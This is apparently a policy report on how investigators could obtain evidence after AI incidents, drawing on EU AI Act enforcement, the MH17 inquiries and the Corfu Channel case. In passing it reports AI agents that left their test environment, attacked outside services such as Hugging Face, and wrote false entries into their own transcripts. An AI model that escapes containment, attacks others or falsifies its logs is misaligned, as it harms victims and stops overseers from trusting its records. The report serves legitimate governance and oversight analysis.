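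Some laws require a foreign company to appoint a local representative so that regulators have someone within reach. Italy's decision against Clearview ordered the company to do this. But a company can ignore such an order as easily as it can ignore a fine, so the requirement works mainly on companies that already want to do business in the country.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

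*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Duties for those companies began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them through its AI Office from 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that are meant to escalate.

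The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts. Article 93 allows it to require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the company before using its powers under Article 92 or 93. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

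The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, at 3 percent of that turnover. The same cap applies whether a company breaks the Act's substantive rules or withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. A developer therefore cannot count on a smaller fine for hiding a breach than for committing it, and the Commission can punish a refusal without proving what the company was hiding.

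*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, describes the access to a model that the European Commission may ask for. This can include the model's source code and weights, the systems that host it, and any access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. METR had to negotiate for less access than this at OpenAI, and never got to run the main research model.

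The regulation also addresses investigators' dependence on the companies they investigate. The Commission must consider, when choosing experts, any contract they have had with a model provider in at least the previous year. That could count against METR and Apollo Research, which both signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The rule makes sense, but few people have experience evaluating frontier models, and many of them got it by working with the developers.

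A company that faces a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, one that looks sound on the evidence so far. The power to order interim measures may be the most useful one for a body with incomplete evidence, because it gives the company a strong reason to supply whatever would change the Commission's mind.

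Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation and must give it to the AI Office on request, so a small part of the provider's evidence is in Europe before any dispute starts. The representative may be a small firm that does this for many clients, and it is unlikely to have incident logs or enough money to pay the provider's fine.

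### What the AI Office did after the summer incidents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set covered model security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some were Chinese.

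The legal force of these letters is not entirely clear. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives their title as "Simple request for information". When the AI Office supervises finished AI systems rather than the models underneath them, a company may decline a simple request, though it can be liable for a misleading reply. For models, Article 101 does not distinguish simple requests from other kinds, and it allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. No company is known to have tested this by refusing.

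In October the requests were reported to have a more specific purpose, but the AI Office may not have sent OpenAI and Anthropic anything new. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying the story, adds that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. But when the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, announced the requests, she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring as their subjects, which match those of the first set from August.

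One apparent breach was already known. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when the company's models left their test environment and reached RubyGems, a software distribution service. The duty to report already applied then, but the Commission could not issue fines until August.

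The Commission spoke more strongly than it acted. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 11 September that it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By early December it had not announced a fine, a recall or any other measure under Article 93 over the incidents. Four months is short by the Commission's standards. It opened its first case against the social network X under another recent law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and issued the first fine two years later.

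The Commission may also lack authority over the models that caused the trouble. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. Regnier responds in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Commission can act from the testing phase onward if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. The Commission also interprets a provider's duties as lasting from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

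The dispute is real because the Act's duties apply to providers who place a model on the market, and it is unclear when those duties begin for a model that never reaches it. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale. The Commission could plausibly demand information about how OpenAI manages the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of that information would bear on the July attack. But it could not order the research model withdrawn from the market, because the model was never on the market.

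### Whether market access can replace a subpoena

The European Commission can make it expensive for a developer in California to withhold evidence, but it cannot jail someone there for refusing, as a court with a subpoena can, or seize a server, as police can. Many people in Brussels think the size of the European market makes up for this lack of power. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, who says that an American address does not put a developer beyond the EU regulator's reach. That is true of a developer with European revenue to lose, but even that developer can choose to pay rather than comply.

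Suppose a developer earns €20 billion a year, €3 billion of it in the EU, and holds a record that would cost it €1 billion in lawsuits if it became public. The largest possible fine for withholding the record is €600 million. On money alone, the developer should withhold the record and pay the fine. If refusal meant losing the European market, it should hand the record over. Regulators therefore depend mainly on the threat of exclusion in the cases that matter most, while the fine is enough in ordinary ones. A developer would also have to weigh its reputation and the chance of repeated fines, which make refusal less attractive than it is in this simple comparison.

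Excluding a model also creates problems for the regulator. European companies that have built products on the model would lose access to it and complain to the Commission. Europe's governments may also need the model themselves, and a regulator that is asking to use a model is in a weak position to threaten a ban. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, before the company agreed in June to share it.

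Washington can make enforcement harder still. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under its competition rules for digital platforms, The Next Web reports. The American export order on Anthropic's models in June also contributed to the delay in testing Mythos, and an unnamed EU official acknowledged that this could happen again, in an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express. Article 92 now gives the Commission the legal right to request a model's weights, but if Washington forbids their export, the developer has to disobey one or the other. It would probably obey Washington, which can arrest its staff.

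The approach fails almost completely against a company that sells nothing in Europe. Clearview's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that all 236 of its clients were police, military or security bodies, and the company says none is in the EU. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping, which closely describes Clearview's business. The ban may keep Clearview out of Europe, but the company says it does not sell there.

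An open licence does not exempt a developer from the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, but recalling a downloadable model achieves almost nothing once thousands of people have copies. The Commission could fine the developer, if the developer has European income, and stop companies in Europe from selling the model as a service. Investigators who have the weights, however, don't need permission to test the model. They could repeat the British institute's replays for as long as they liked and examine the model's internal workings. They still wouldn't have access to the training records or know what the developer's staff knew.

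Even when the threat of losing market access gets a company to answer, the regulator needs enough staff to use the answers. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its duties, which Benifei considers far too few. Most other countries have a smaller market to withhold and fewer specialists. Kenya or Peru could ask OpenAI the same questions as Brussels, but OpenAI would lose much less by ignoring them. Several small countries could get closer to the EU's position by asking together and agreeing to act jointly if refused. They would have to keep to the agreement even when one of them wanted the model more than the answers.

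## The investigations of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17

States have investigated air accidents together under a treaty since the 1940s, and people who want an independent investigator for AI incidents usually have this system in mind. Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was an unusually hard case for it. A missile hit the plane over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 and killed all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. Russia, the main suspect, denied involvement and withheld much of what it knew.

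### Who investigates an air accident

The Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. When a foreign aircraft crashes and someone dies, Article 26 of the convention requires the state where it crashed to open an inquiry. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) contains the detailed procedure.

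The state where the aircraft crashed leads the inquiry but may delegate it to another state. The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each appoint a representative, who may examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. A state that lost citizens may send an expert with narrower rights. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* lists these rights as visiting the scene, seeing the facts that the leading state releases, and receiving the final report.

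The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, which works badly when that country is responsible for the crash. In 2020, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and then ran the official inquiry. A similar rule for AI incidents would usually put the victim's country in charge, which seems better, but an AI agent can damage computers in twenty countries in one afternoon. Countries would need to agree in advance which of them leads in such cases.

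Companies take part only through states. If a Boeing aircraft crashes in Kenya, Boeing's engineers can join the inquiry as advisers to the American representative. The convention is an agreement between governments, so Boeing's own duties come from national law. An AI treaty built the same way would give Portugal a right to ask the United States for a developer's logs, but Portugal would depend on the United States to make the developer produce them.

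States accept these duties partly because any of them may need the same help after a crash abroad. This reciprocity is weaker for AI. The United States might want access to a Chinese developer's records, but Portugal has no frontier developer whose records it could offer in exchange.

### Comments without a veto

The state leading the investigation should issue a preliminary report within 30 days. It later sends a draft of the final report to the other participating states, which normally have 60 days to comment. It must then either amend the report or, if the commenting state wishes, attach the comments. A state that disagrees gets its view published but cannot block the report. By contrast, Anthropic had the right to stop METR's October review.

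If the state leading an investigation publishes nothing, Annex 13 also lets another participating state ask permission to issue its own statement on the safety issues. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a summary by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, the state should issue its statement if it gets no reply within 30 days. An AI developer could accept the same rule in its access terms, so that it could not delay a report indefinitely by failing to answer.

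An Annex 13 inquiry does not assign blame, and ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any proceedings on blame or liability to be separate. Annex 13 also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than the inquiry, because pilots and engineers are likely to speak more openly if prosecutors cannot easily use what they say. A national authority can still allow disclosure if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future inquiries.

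The Canadian Bar Association's *Airline Shootdown Incidents* argues that these inquiries fail victims when a state is at fault, because they offer neither accountability nor a remedy. The technical inquiry into MH17 offered neither, but the countries that lost citizens on the flight also used other procedures.

| Body | Source of authority | Result | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Safety Board, 2014–15 | Annex 13 and delegation by Ukraine | A Buk missile destroyed the aircraft | Advisory |
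| Joint Investigation Team, 2014–23 | Agreement between five states | The launcher came from a Russian army unit | Evidence for prosecutors |
| District Court of The Hague, 2020–22 | Dutch criminal law | Three life sentences and one acquittal | Enforceable where police can reach the men |
| ICAO Council, 2022–25 | Article 84 of the Chicago Convention | Russia broke the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft | Binding, but suspended during the appeal |
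| European Court of Human Rights, 2020–25 | European Convention on Human Rights | Russia violated the rights of victims and relatives | Binding, but Russia rejects it |
| International Court of Justice, since 2025 | Article 84 of the Chicago Convention | Pending | Its judgment will be final and binding |

### What the wreckage showed

Ukraine had the duty to investigate because the aircraft fell on its territory. Within a week it delegated the inquiry to the Dutch Safety Board, an independent agency. Russia cooperated to some extent at this stage, sending a representative and commenting on the draft. Almaz-Antey, the Russian company that makes the Buk anti-aircraft system, also offered its own calculations.

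Fighting kept the board's investigators away from the site until November, but armed separatists had handed over the flight recorders within days. The investigators recovered enough wreckage to rebuild the front of the aircraft. Some of the metal fragments they found in the cockpit and in the crew's bodies were shaped like bow ties, which pointed to one type of Buk warhead. The cockpit recording ended with a sound peak that lasted a few milliseconds, and when it reached each microphone helped the investigators locate the explosion just outside the cockpit, on the left.

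Annex 13 sets no standard of proof. The board worked largely by elimination, ruling out a bomb on board, a mechanical failure and an attack by another aircraft. In October 2015 it concluded that a Buk missile launched from within a 320-square-kilometre area of eastern Ukraine had destroyed MH17. It left the question of who fired the missile to the criminal investigation. It also found that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close the airspace beforehand. Ukraine had handed the investigation to the board, so this criticism is good evidence of the board's independence.

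The board had less success obtaining evidence from Russia. Russia supplied a video of its radar screens but said it had not kept the underlying data. In September 2016, almost a year after the board's final report, Russia announced that it had found some of that data.

### The criminal investigation and trial

Bernama (2025) reports that Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine carried out the criminal inquiry as a Joint Investigation Team. Each country collected evidence under its own laws and shared it with the others. The team had to do its own forensic work because Dutch law bars prosecutors from using the safety board's reports as evidence.

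The team had about 150,000 intercepted phone calls, most of them from Ukraine's security service. Ukraine was an interested party, so a court could not trust its recordings without corroboration. Investigators compared the calls with phone company records of the masts each phone had used, and with photographs and videos that residents had posted of a Buk launcher travelling through towns in eastern Ukraine. Anyone forging the calls would have had to make them match material held by strangers, some of it already public.

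In 2018 the team announced that the launcher came from a Russian army unit, which Dutch News (2025) identifies as based in Kursk. The team had compared marks and damage on the launcher filmed in Ukraine with those on one filmed earlier in a Russian military convoy.

Friendly governments also withheld evidence. The United States said its satellites had detected the missile launch, but it gave Dutch prosecutors a written memorandum, and the trial court never received the images. Investigators of an AI incident may have the same difficulty with an intelligence agency that observed an attack through its own sensors and doesn't want to reveal them.

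Dutch courts can try people for murdering Dutch citizens abroad, and Ukraine transferred its right to prosecute for the other victims. The trial began in March 2020. Three of the four defendants, Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky and Leonid Kharchenko, ignored it. The fourth, Oleg Pulatov, stayed away but hired lawyers, who challenged the evidence and proposed other explanations. A judge also questioned an Almaz-Antey expert about the launch site. The lawyers' challenges tested the case against all four men, which makes the verdict more reliable than one reached with nobody arguing for the defence.

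The judges could convict only on lawful evidence that convinced them beyond reasonable doubt. In November 2022 they sentenced Girkin, Dubinsky and Kharchenko to life in prison for their parts in deploying the launcher. They acquitted Pulatov for lack of evidence, which suggests that they took this standard seriously. The court did not identify the crew member who fired or establish exactly why the crew did so, but the convictions did not depend on either fact.

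Russia's denials also deprived the defendants of a possible defence. Soldiers in a war between states normally have immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. But Russia had denied that the separatists were fighting for it, so the court held that the defendants could not claim this immunity. The judges could rely on Russia's public denial without knowing what its internal records contained.

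Russia has not extradited any of the three convicted men, and none has served his sentence, NL Times reports. The investigation team stopped work in February 2023. It reported strong indications that President Putin had approved supplying the Buk system, but not enough proof to prosecute, and it had run out of ways to identify the crew without Russian help. Using evidence from outside Russia, investigators had traced the attack from the wreckage to a particular army unit, but they could not establish who in that unit had given the order. Similarly, people investigating an AI incident with evidence from a victim will probably be unable to establish what the developer's managers knew.

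### Russia before the ICAO Council

Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, reproduced in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, lets a member state bring a dispute about the convention to ICAO's Council if negotiation fails. The Council has 36 member states, and a party to the dispute cannot vote. Russia accepted this procedure when it joined the convention, so Australia and the Netherlands did not need its agreement to file their case in March 2022. Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) reports that Russia stopped taking part in June 2024, saying the Council had no jurisdiction.

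The Council continued without Russia. On 12 May 2025 it voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law", as ICAO announced. This was its first decision on the merits of a dispute between member states. The Council found that Russia had breached Article 3 bis, which bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. On 30 June it issued its reasons and ordered the parties to negotiate reparations in good faith. In August, Australia and the Netherlands asked Russia to begin talks, but Russia did not respond, according to The Brussels Times' *EU renews MH17 justice call as Russia contests reparations years later*. On 18 September Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states.

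The appeal automatically suspended the Council's decision under Article 86, so Russia could ignore the last stage of the case and still halt the decision. Russia filed its main written argument on 29 June 2026, and Australia and the Netherlands have until 29 January 2027 to answer, according to the timetable in the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025). In November 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said it was challenging the decision on nine grounds, according to the state news agency ПРАЙМ in *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

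One of Russia's grounds is that the Chicago Convention does not cover an aircraft shot down in an armed conflict, because Article 89 preserves the "freedom of action" of states in wartime. The Council had read the exception more narrowly, as protecting operations that comply with the law of war. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, argues that a state which starts a war unlawfully should not benefit from the exception at all. He concedes that this would be difficult to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has found that Russia committed aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014. An AI treaty would almost certainly contain an exception for national security. The drafters should specify who decides whether it applies, or a state could use it to stop an inquiry at the start.

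The American Society of International Law lists Russia's fallback arguments, which concern the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia and the Council's powers. The convention sets no standard of proof for the Council, so Russia can argue that the Council chose the wrong one. A new AI body could avoid that argument by setting the standard in its founding rules.

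Russia also objects to the judges and the investigators. TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* quotes the Russian foreign ministry's complaint, which is accurate, that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges. According to Bernama, the members also voted in private and did not publish the full result. The Council did no investigation of its own and relied on the Dutch Safety Board and the joint team, although the Netherlands had led both inquiries and was now a party to the case.

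In *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, Foysal (2025) expects the International Court to re-examine both the facts and the law, perhaps with some deference to the Council on evidence. The Court can do this because the Council gave reasons for its decision, which it had failed to do in earlier disputes. Full review by independent judges would answer much of the objection that the Council is a political body. An AI council made up of governments would need a similar appeal process, though its founders could let urgent safety measures stay in force until the appeal court rules.

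The Council's use of the safety board's report also creates a problem for no-blame inquiries. Russia took part in an inquiry that was not supposed to assign blame, and ten years later the Council used the report to help find Russia responsible. Lawyers for an AI developer would advise their client to expect the same. One solution is to let courts use raw records, such as logs, while keeping interviews and the investigators' opinions for safety purposes only. Developers would then have less reason to keep their engineers away from investigators, and victims could still sue.

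### The European Court's judgment

The Netherlands had brought a separate case to the European Court of Human Rights in 2020. Russia left the court's system on 16 September 2022, but the court kept jurisdiction over events before that date. The court joined the Dutch case to Ukraine's complaints about the wider war and ruled unanimously on 9 July 2025.

The European Court of Human Rights normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which can come from several strong inferences that agree, and it may take a state's failure to cooperate into account. ULAG, a Ukrainian legal advocacy group, notes that the court relied on evidence from the Dutch criminal proceedings. The court found that the missile crew had fired without taking any measures to verify the target. It also found that Russia had failed to investigate properly, given out inaccurate and fabricated information, and obstructed other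 countries' inquiries.

These failures were themselves violations. The court could establish them from Russia's public statements and replies to investigators, without knowing what was in Russia's military files. If an AI tribunal could penalise withholding information in itself, as the European Commission can, it could reach at least one firm conclusion about a developer that refused to cooperate.

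The judgment is binding, and the court can still award damages. *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine* quotes Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov as saying of the judgment, "we consider it void." In September 2026, the five countries of the investigation team were still asking for Russia's full cooperation (Government of the Netherlands, *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States*, 2026).

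A state's consent to one kind of case does not let a court decide another, even when the facts are the same. This limited an earlier case, examined by Radončić, that Ukraine brought against Russia at the International Court of Justice in 2017, partly over MH17. Ukraine relied on a convention against financing terrorism because both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction under it. In 2024 the Court held that "funds" in that convention did not include weapons, so it never decided whether Russia had supplied the missile.

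### How many independent findings there are

A safety board, a criminal court, an international council and a human rights court reached compatible conclusions about MH17, but they shared much of their evidence. The Council relied on the two Dutch-led inquiries, and the European Court used material from the criminal case. If the intercepted calls had been forged, several of the findings would have been weaker at once.

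The variety of the evidence is a better reason for confidence. Metal fragments, phone records and residents' videos came from people and places that nobody could easily have coordinated, and the defence had a chance to challenge them in The Hague. An AI panel should ask how many independent sources support a fact. Three reports based on the same developer transcripts would provide little more support than one.

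### What could serve as wreckage

An aircraft's wreckage usually falls outside the control of whoever caused the crash, but an AI developer holds most of its system's logs and can alter or delete them. Aviation had a comparable case after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, when the Soviet Union secretly recovered the flight recorders and hid them for about nine years. Without them, ICAO's first inquiry could only suggest why the airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace. Its second inquiry had the recorders and found in 1993 that the crew had left the autopilot on a constant heading.

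The victims of an AI agent often hold the evidence that most resembles wreckage. Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of the agents' actions from its own systems before it had OpenAI's account. Such records contain times, commands and stolen credentials, but seldom the agent's reasoning. Victims also tend to clean up quickly, as GitHub did after the British institute's test. Before cleaning up, the victim should make a complete copy of the evidence and give it to someone outside the dispute.

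Cloud companies may have a second set of records, because many developers rent computing power from them. A provider may be able to tell when particular machines ran, how much data left them and which account gave the instructions. It usually can't supply the agent's reasoning if the developer encrypts the files. The provider also has a reason to protect the developer, who is a valuable customer, and the two are often in the same country.

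Police have some legal routes to these records. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime lets one member state ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the requesting state prepares a full request. Portuguese police could use this to stop an American provider from routinely deleting the records before the full request is ready. Britain has a faster agreement with the United States that lets it send orders in serious criminal cases directly to American companies. But American law forbids partner governments to use such agreements to target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States. Britain could therefore use the agreement to investigate a British hacker who had misused a model, but not the model's American developer.

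Retained copies of the model are a third source. Investigators can download an open-weight model, and cloud companies may host particular versions of a closed one. A research model that never leaves the developer, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, has no outside copy. The developer would have to preserve it, and investigators would need to check that the developer had handed over the right version.

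They could do this with a victim's log, if it contained enough of the model's inputs and outputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so investigators can calculate how probable the recorded text was under each candidate version. Small differences between versions add up over a long log. If the correct version gives the recorded tokens a natural log-probability that is higher by an average of 0.01 per token than a similar version does, the difference over 10,000 tokens is 100, which makes the record e¹⁰⁰ times as probable under the correct version. The test requires the original settings and the full input. The log would serve much the same purpose as the bow-tie fragments that identified the warhead.

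Developers could also make their own logs harder to change undetected. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. A developer could send a hash of each hour's logs to an outside custodian without disclosing the contents. In a dispute, investigators would recalculate the hashes from the logs they received and compare them with the custodian's. A match would show that nobody had changed the file since the deposit. Investigators would also notice a missing file, because the custodian would still have its hash.

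A hash cannot show that the log was accurate when the developer made it. Some of OpenAI's agents put false entries in their own transcripts, and a later hash would have preserved those entries. The recording system therefore has to be outside the agent's control, as a flight recorder is largely outside a pilot's. Aviation law requires airlines to fit recorders before a crash, and AI investigators would similarly need logging, hashing and model retention to be in place before an incident, through national law or through terms that developers accept in advance.

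## The Corfu Channel case and what may be inferred from withheld evidence

Logs and stored models help investigators only if the developer lets someone examine them. If it refuses, a body that cannot compel evidence has to decide whether the refusal counts as evidence. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in Corfu Channel, its first contentious case (a dispute between states that ends in a binding judgment). The Court can ask a government for documents but can only take formal note of a refusal. In 1949 it inferred that Albania had known about a minefield, but it inferred nothing from Britain's refusal to hand over its naval orders.

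### How Albania came before the Court

On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. In Albanian waters the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. A second destroyer, *Volage*, took it in tow and struck another. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42. The British navy had cleared the channel of mines in 1944 and found none when it checked again in early 1945. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers returned against Albania's express wishes and cut loose 22 recently laid mines.

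Britain went first to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution against Albania. In April 1947 the Council recommended that both governments take the dispute to the Court. A recommendation could not give the Court jurisdiction, and Albania was not yet a UN member, but it accepted the Court's jurisdiction in a letter of 2 July 1947. Because of that letter, the judges rejected Albania's later objection to the case by fifteen votes to one (Kaur, 2023).

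The two governments then signed a special agreement asking the Court whether Albania was responsible for the explosions, and whether the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by the October passage or the November minesweeping. The Court therefore ruled on Albania's complaint too, and it found unanimously that the minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty. An AI developer might also consent more readily to a panel that could examine the other side's conduct, such as a victim's careless security or a government's badly designed test.

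### What the naval experts tested

Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines, but hardly argued the point because Albania had no navy. It argued more seriously that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships at Sibenik a few days before the explosions. The International Court of Justice, in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), held that so serious a charge required more certainty than this evidence provided. The court never established who laid the mines. Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge.

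The Court appointed three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, to advise on this. Their first report did not settle the matter, so the judges sent them to investigate on site, and two of them visited Sibenik and the Albanian port of Saranda, near the minefield. On a moonless night in January 1949, they had a small motor ship sail without lights past a monastery where Albania had said it kept a lookout. Observers there heard the engine at 1,800 metres and could see the ship at up to about 1,900 metres. The experts estimated that laying the mines had taken more than two hours, and that the minelaying ships had passed within about 500 metres of the coast. They concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch in normal weather must have noticed the minelaying.

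This resembled the replays that the British institute later ran on Mythos 5. It required Albania's permission to enter the country, but nothing from Albania's files.

### What Albania must have known

The Court held that control of the coast did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines, and did not shift the burden of proof. But a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents a victim from getting direct proof of what happened there. The Court therefore allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided those inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

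The judges considered the experts' tests together with Albania's conduct. Albania had been watching the strait closely, had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946, and had insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass. After the minefield was discovered, it protested against the British minesweeping but not against whoever had mined its waters. Greece immediately set up an inquiry into the explosions, and Albania did not. The Court thought this behaviour hard to reconcile with ignorance of the minefield. An Albanian lookout had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, and the Court held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, for failing to warn them.

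Judge Milovan Zoričić disagreed, arguing that Albania's new government had no diplomatic experience, so its reactions revealed little. The experts had also assumed a normal watch and normal weather, although nobody knew what date the mines were laid. The majority could answer part of this, because Albania itself had said where its lookouts were posted, but the majority had no comparable answer on the weather.

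An AI developer has similar control over its own servers. On the Court's reasoning, an attack launched from those servers would not prove that the developer's managers knew about it. But if the company had told customers that it monitored every agent around the clock, it would struggle to claim that it noticed nothing for two days. Investigators could ask to run the agent's transcript through the company's monitors, much as the naval experts tested the lookouts.

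### The orders Britain withheld

Albania's complaint about the October passage depended on whether the passage was "innocent", meaning that it did not threaten the coastal state. A report by the commander of *Volage* mentioned orders code-named XCU, and the Court asked Britain to produce them. Britain's representative refused, citing naval secrecy, and British witnesses would not answer questions about the orders.

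The judges held that they could not draw conclusions from the refusal that differed from those the events supported. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and had not opened fire even after two of them hit mines. The Court found, by fourteen votes to two, that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

The orders later became public, and *The Corfu Channel Case* (Carty, 2004) reproduces them along with the British government's private arguments about whether to disclose them. The admiral had written that the purpose was to "test the Albanian reactions". His ships were not to fire first. If Albania fired, they were to bombard its guns with the help of spotter aircraft, and he hoped to finish within an hour. The Attorney General thought Britain would probably lose its damages if it disclosed the orders. The Lord Chancellor thought honesty required giving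 them to the Court. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, decided to withhold them.

Carty concludes that the government's lawyers and the Admiralty opposed producing the orders mainly because they were worried about losing the case, not about security. The Court had asked for the orders for its own use, so Albania did not need to see them, and the Admiralty conceded that its security objections were too weak to justify withholding them if only the judges would see them. Some officials did fear that eastern European judges would leak whatever they saw.

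An adverse inference would have been correct that British officials thought the orders would hurt them, but it might have been wrong about whether the passage was lawful. The Court accepted that Britain could send ships to test Albania's attitude, and Britain planned to bombard only if Albania fired first. Carty thinks the deception was probably unnecessary. A party's refusal to produce a document is evidence of how it expects others to read it, and that expectation may be mistaken.

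The Court made a less defensible choice when it repeated the British representative's assurance that the orders concerned only what to do if Albania fired. In his closing speech he went further and told the judges that XCU could not have authorised anything but a peaceful passage. Even a tribunal that draws no inference from a refusal to produce evidence should give no weight to the refusing party's description of that evidence. Outsiders could not check the British description for decades. A question in Parliament, recorded in Hansard (1981), mentioned 101 items from the British case records that were still closed to the public.

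The difference in evidence helps reconcile the two rulings, which can otherwise look like a double standard that favoured the stronger country. The Court inferred Albania's knowledge from its conduct and the experts' tests. Albania, however, wanted the Court to infer a hostile purpose mainly from a missing document, even though evidence of how the ships had behaved pointed the other way.

### Nearly 47 years to collect the money

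Albania took part in the case until the Court found it liable. In June 1949 it told the Court that the special agreement let the judges decide whether it owed compensation but not how much, an argument they had already rejected in April. Albania then stayed away from the hearing on the amount.

When one side is absent, the Court's Statute still requires the Court to satisfy itself that the other side's claim is well founded. The judges asked a Dutch admiral and the Dutch navy's head of ship construction to check Britain's figures. They valued the loss of *Saumarez* at nearly £17,000 more than Britain had claimed, and the damage to *Volage* at about £3,000 less. In December, the Court awarded Britain the full £843,947 it had claimed in a second judgment, also titled *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). If a developer ignores a panel judging an AI incident, the panel could likewise have its own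 experts test the claimant's case, so that nobody can dismiss the result as a win by default.

The judgment was final and binding, but Albania did not pay. Britain could have asked the Security Council to enforce it, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The asset closest to Britain's reach was gold that Germany had taken from Rome in 1943. A 1951 agreement between Britain, France and the United States, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1951), gives the amount as about 2,339 kilograms and records Albania's claim to it. Italy also claimed the gold, but in 1954 the International Court declined to rule on Italy's claim because doing so would have meant judging Albania's conduct without its consent.

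The gold therefore stayed with a commission run by the three governments. In 1981 a minister told Parliament that Britain could not decide alone what happened to it, but still expected Albania to comply with the judgment (Hansard, 1981). By 1990 Britain's stated policy was to agree to release the gold only once Albania had paid (Hansard, 1990). The two countries reached a settlement in May 1992, after the fall of Albania's communist government. According to the CIA's *British and Albanians Agree on Gold and Claims Settlement*, a declassified American embassy cable, the settlement was for $2 million and Britain dropped its objection to returning the gold. Albania settled the claim on 29 October 1996, when the transfer of the gold was concluded (Hansard, 1996).

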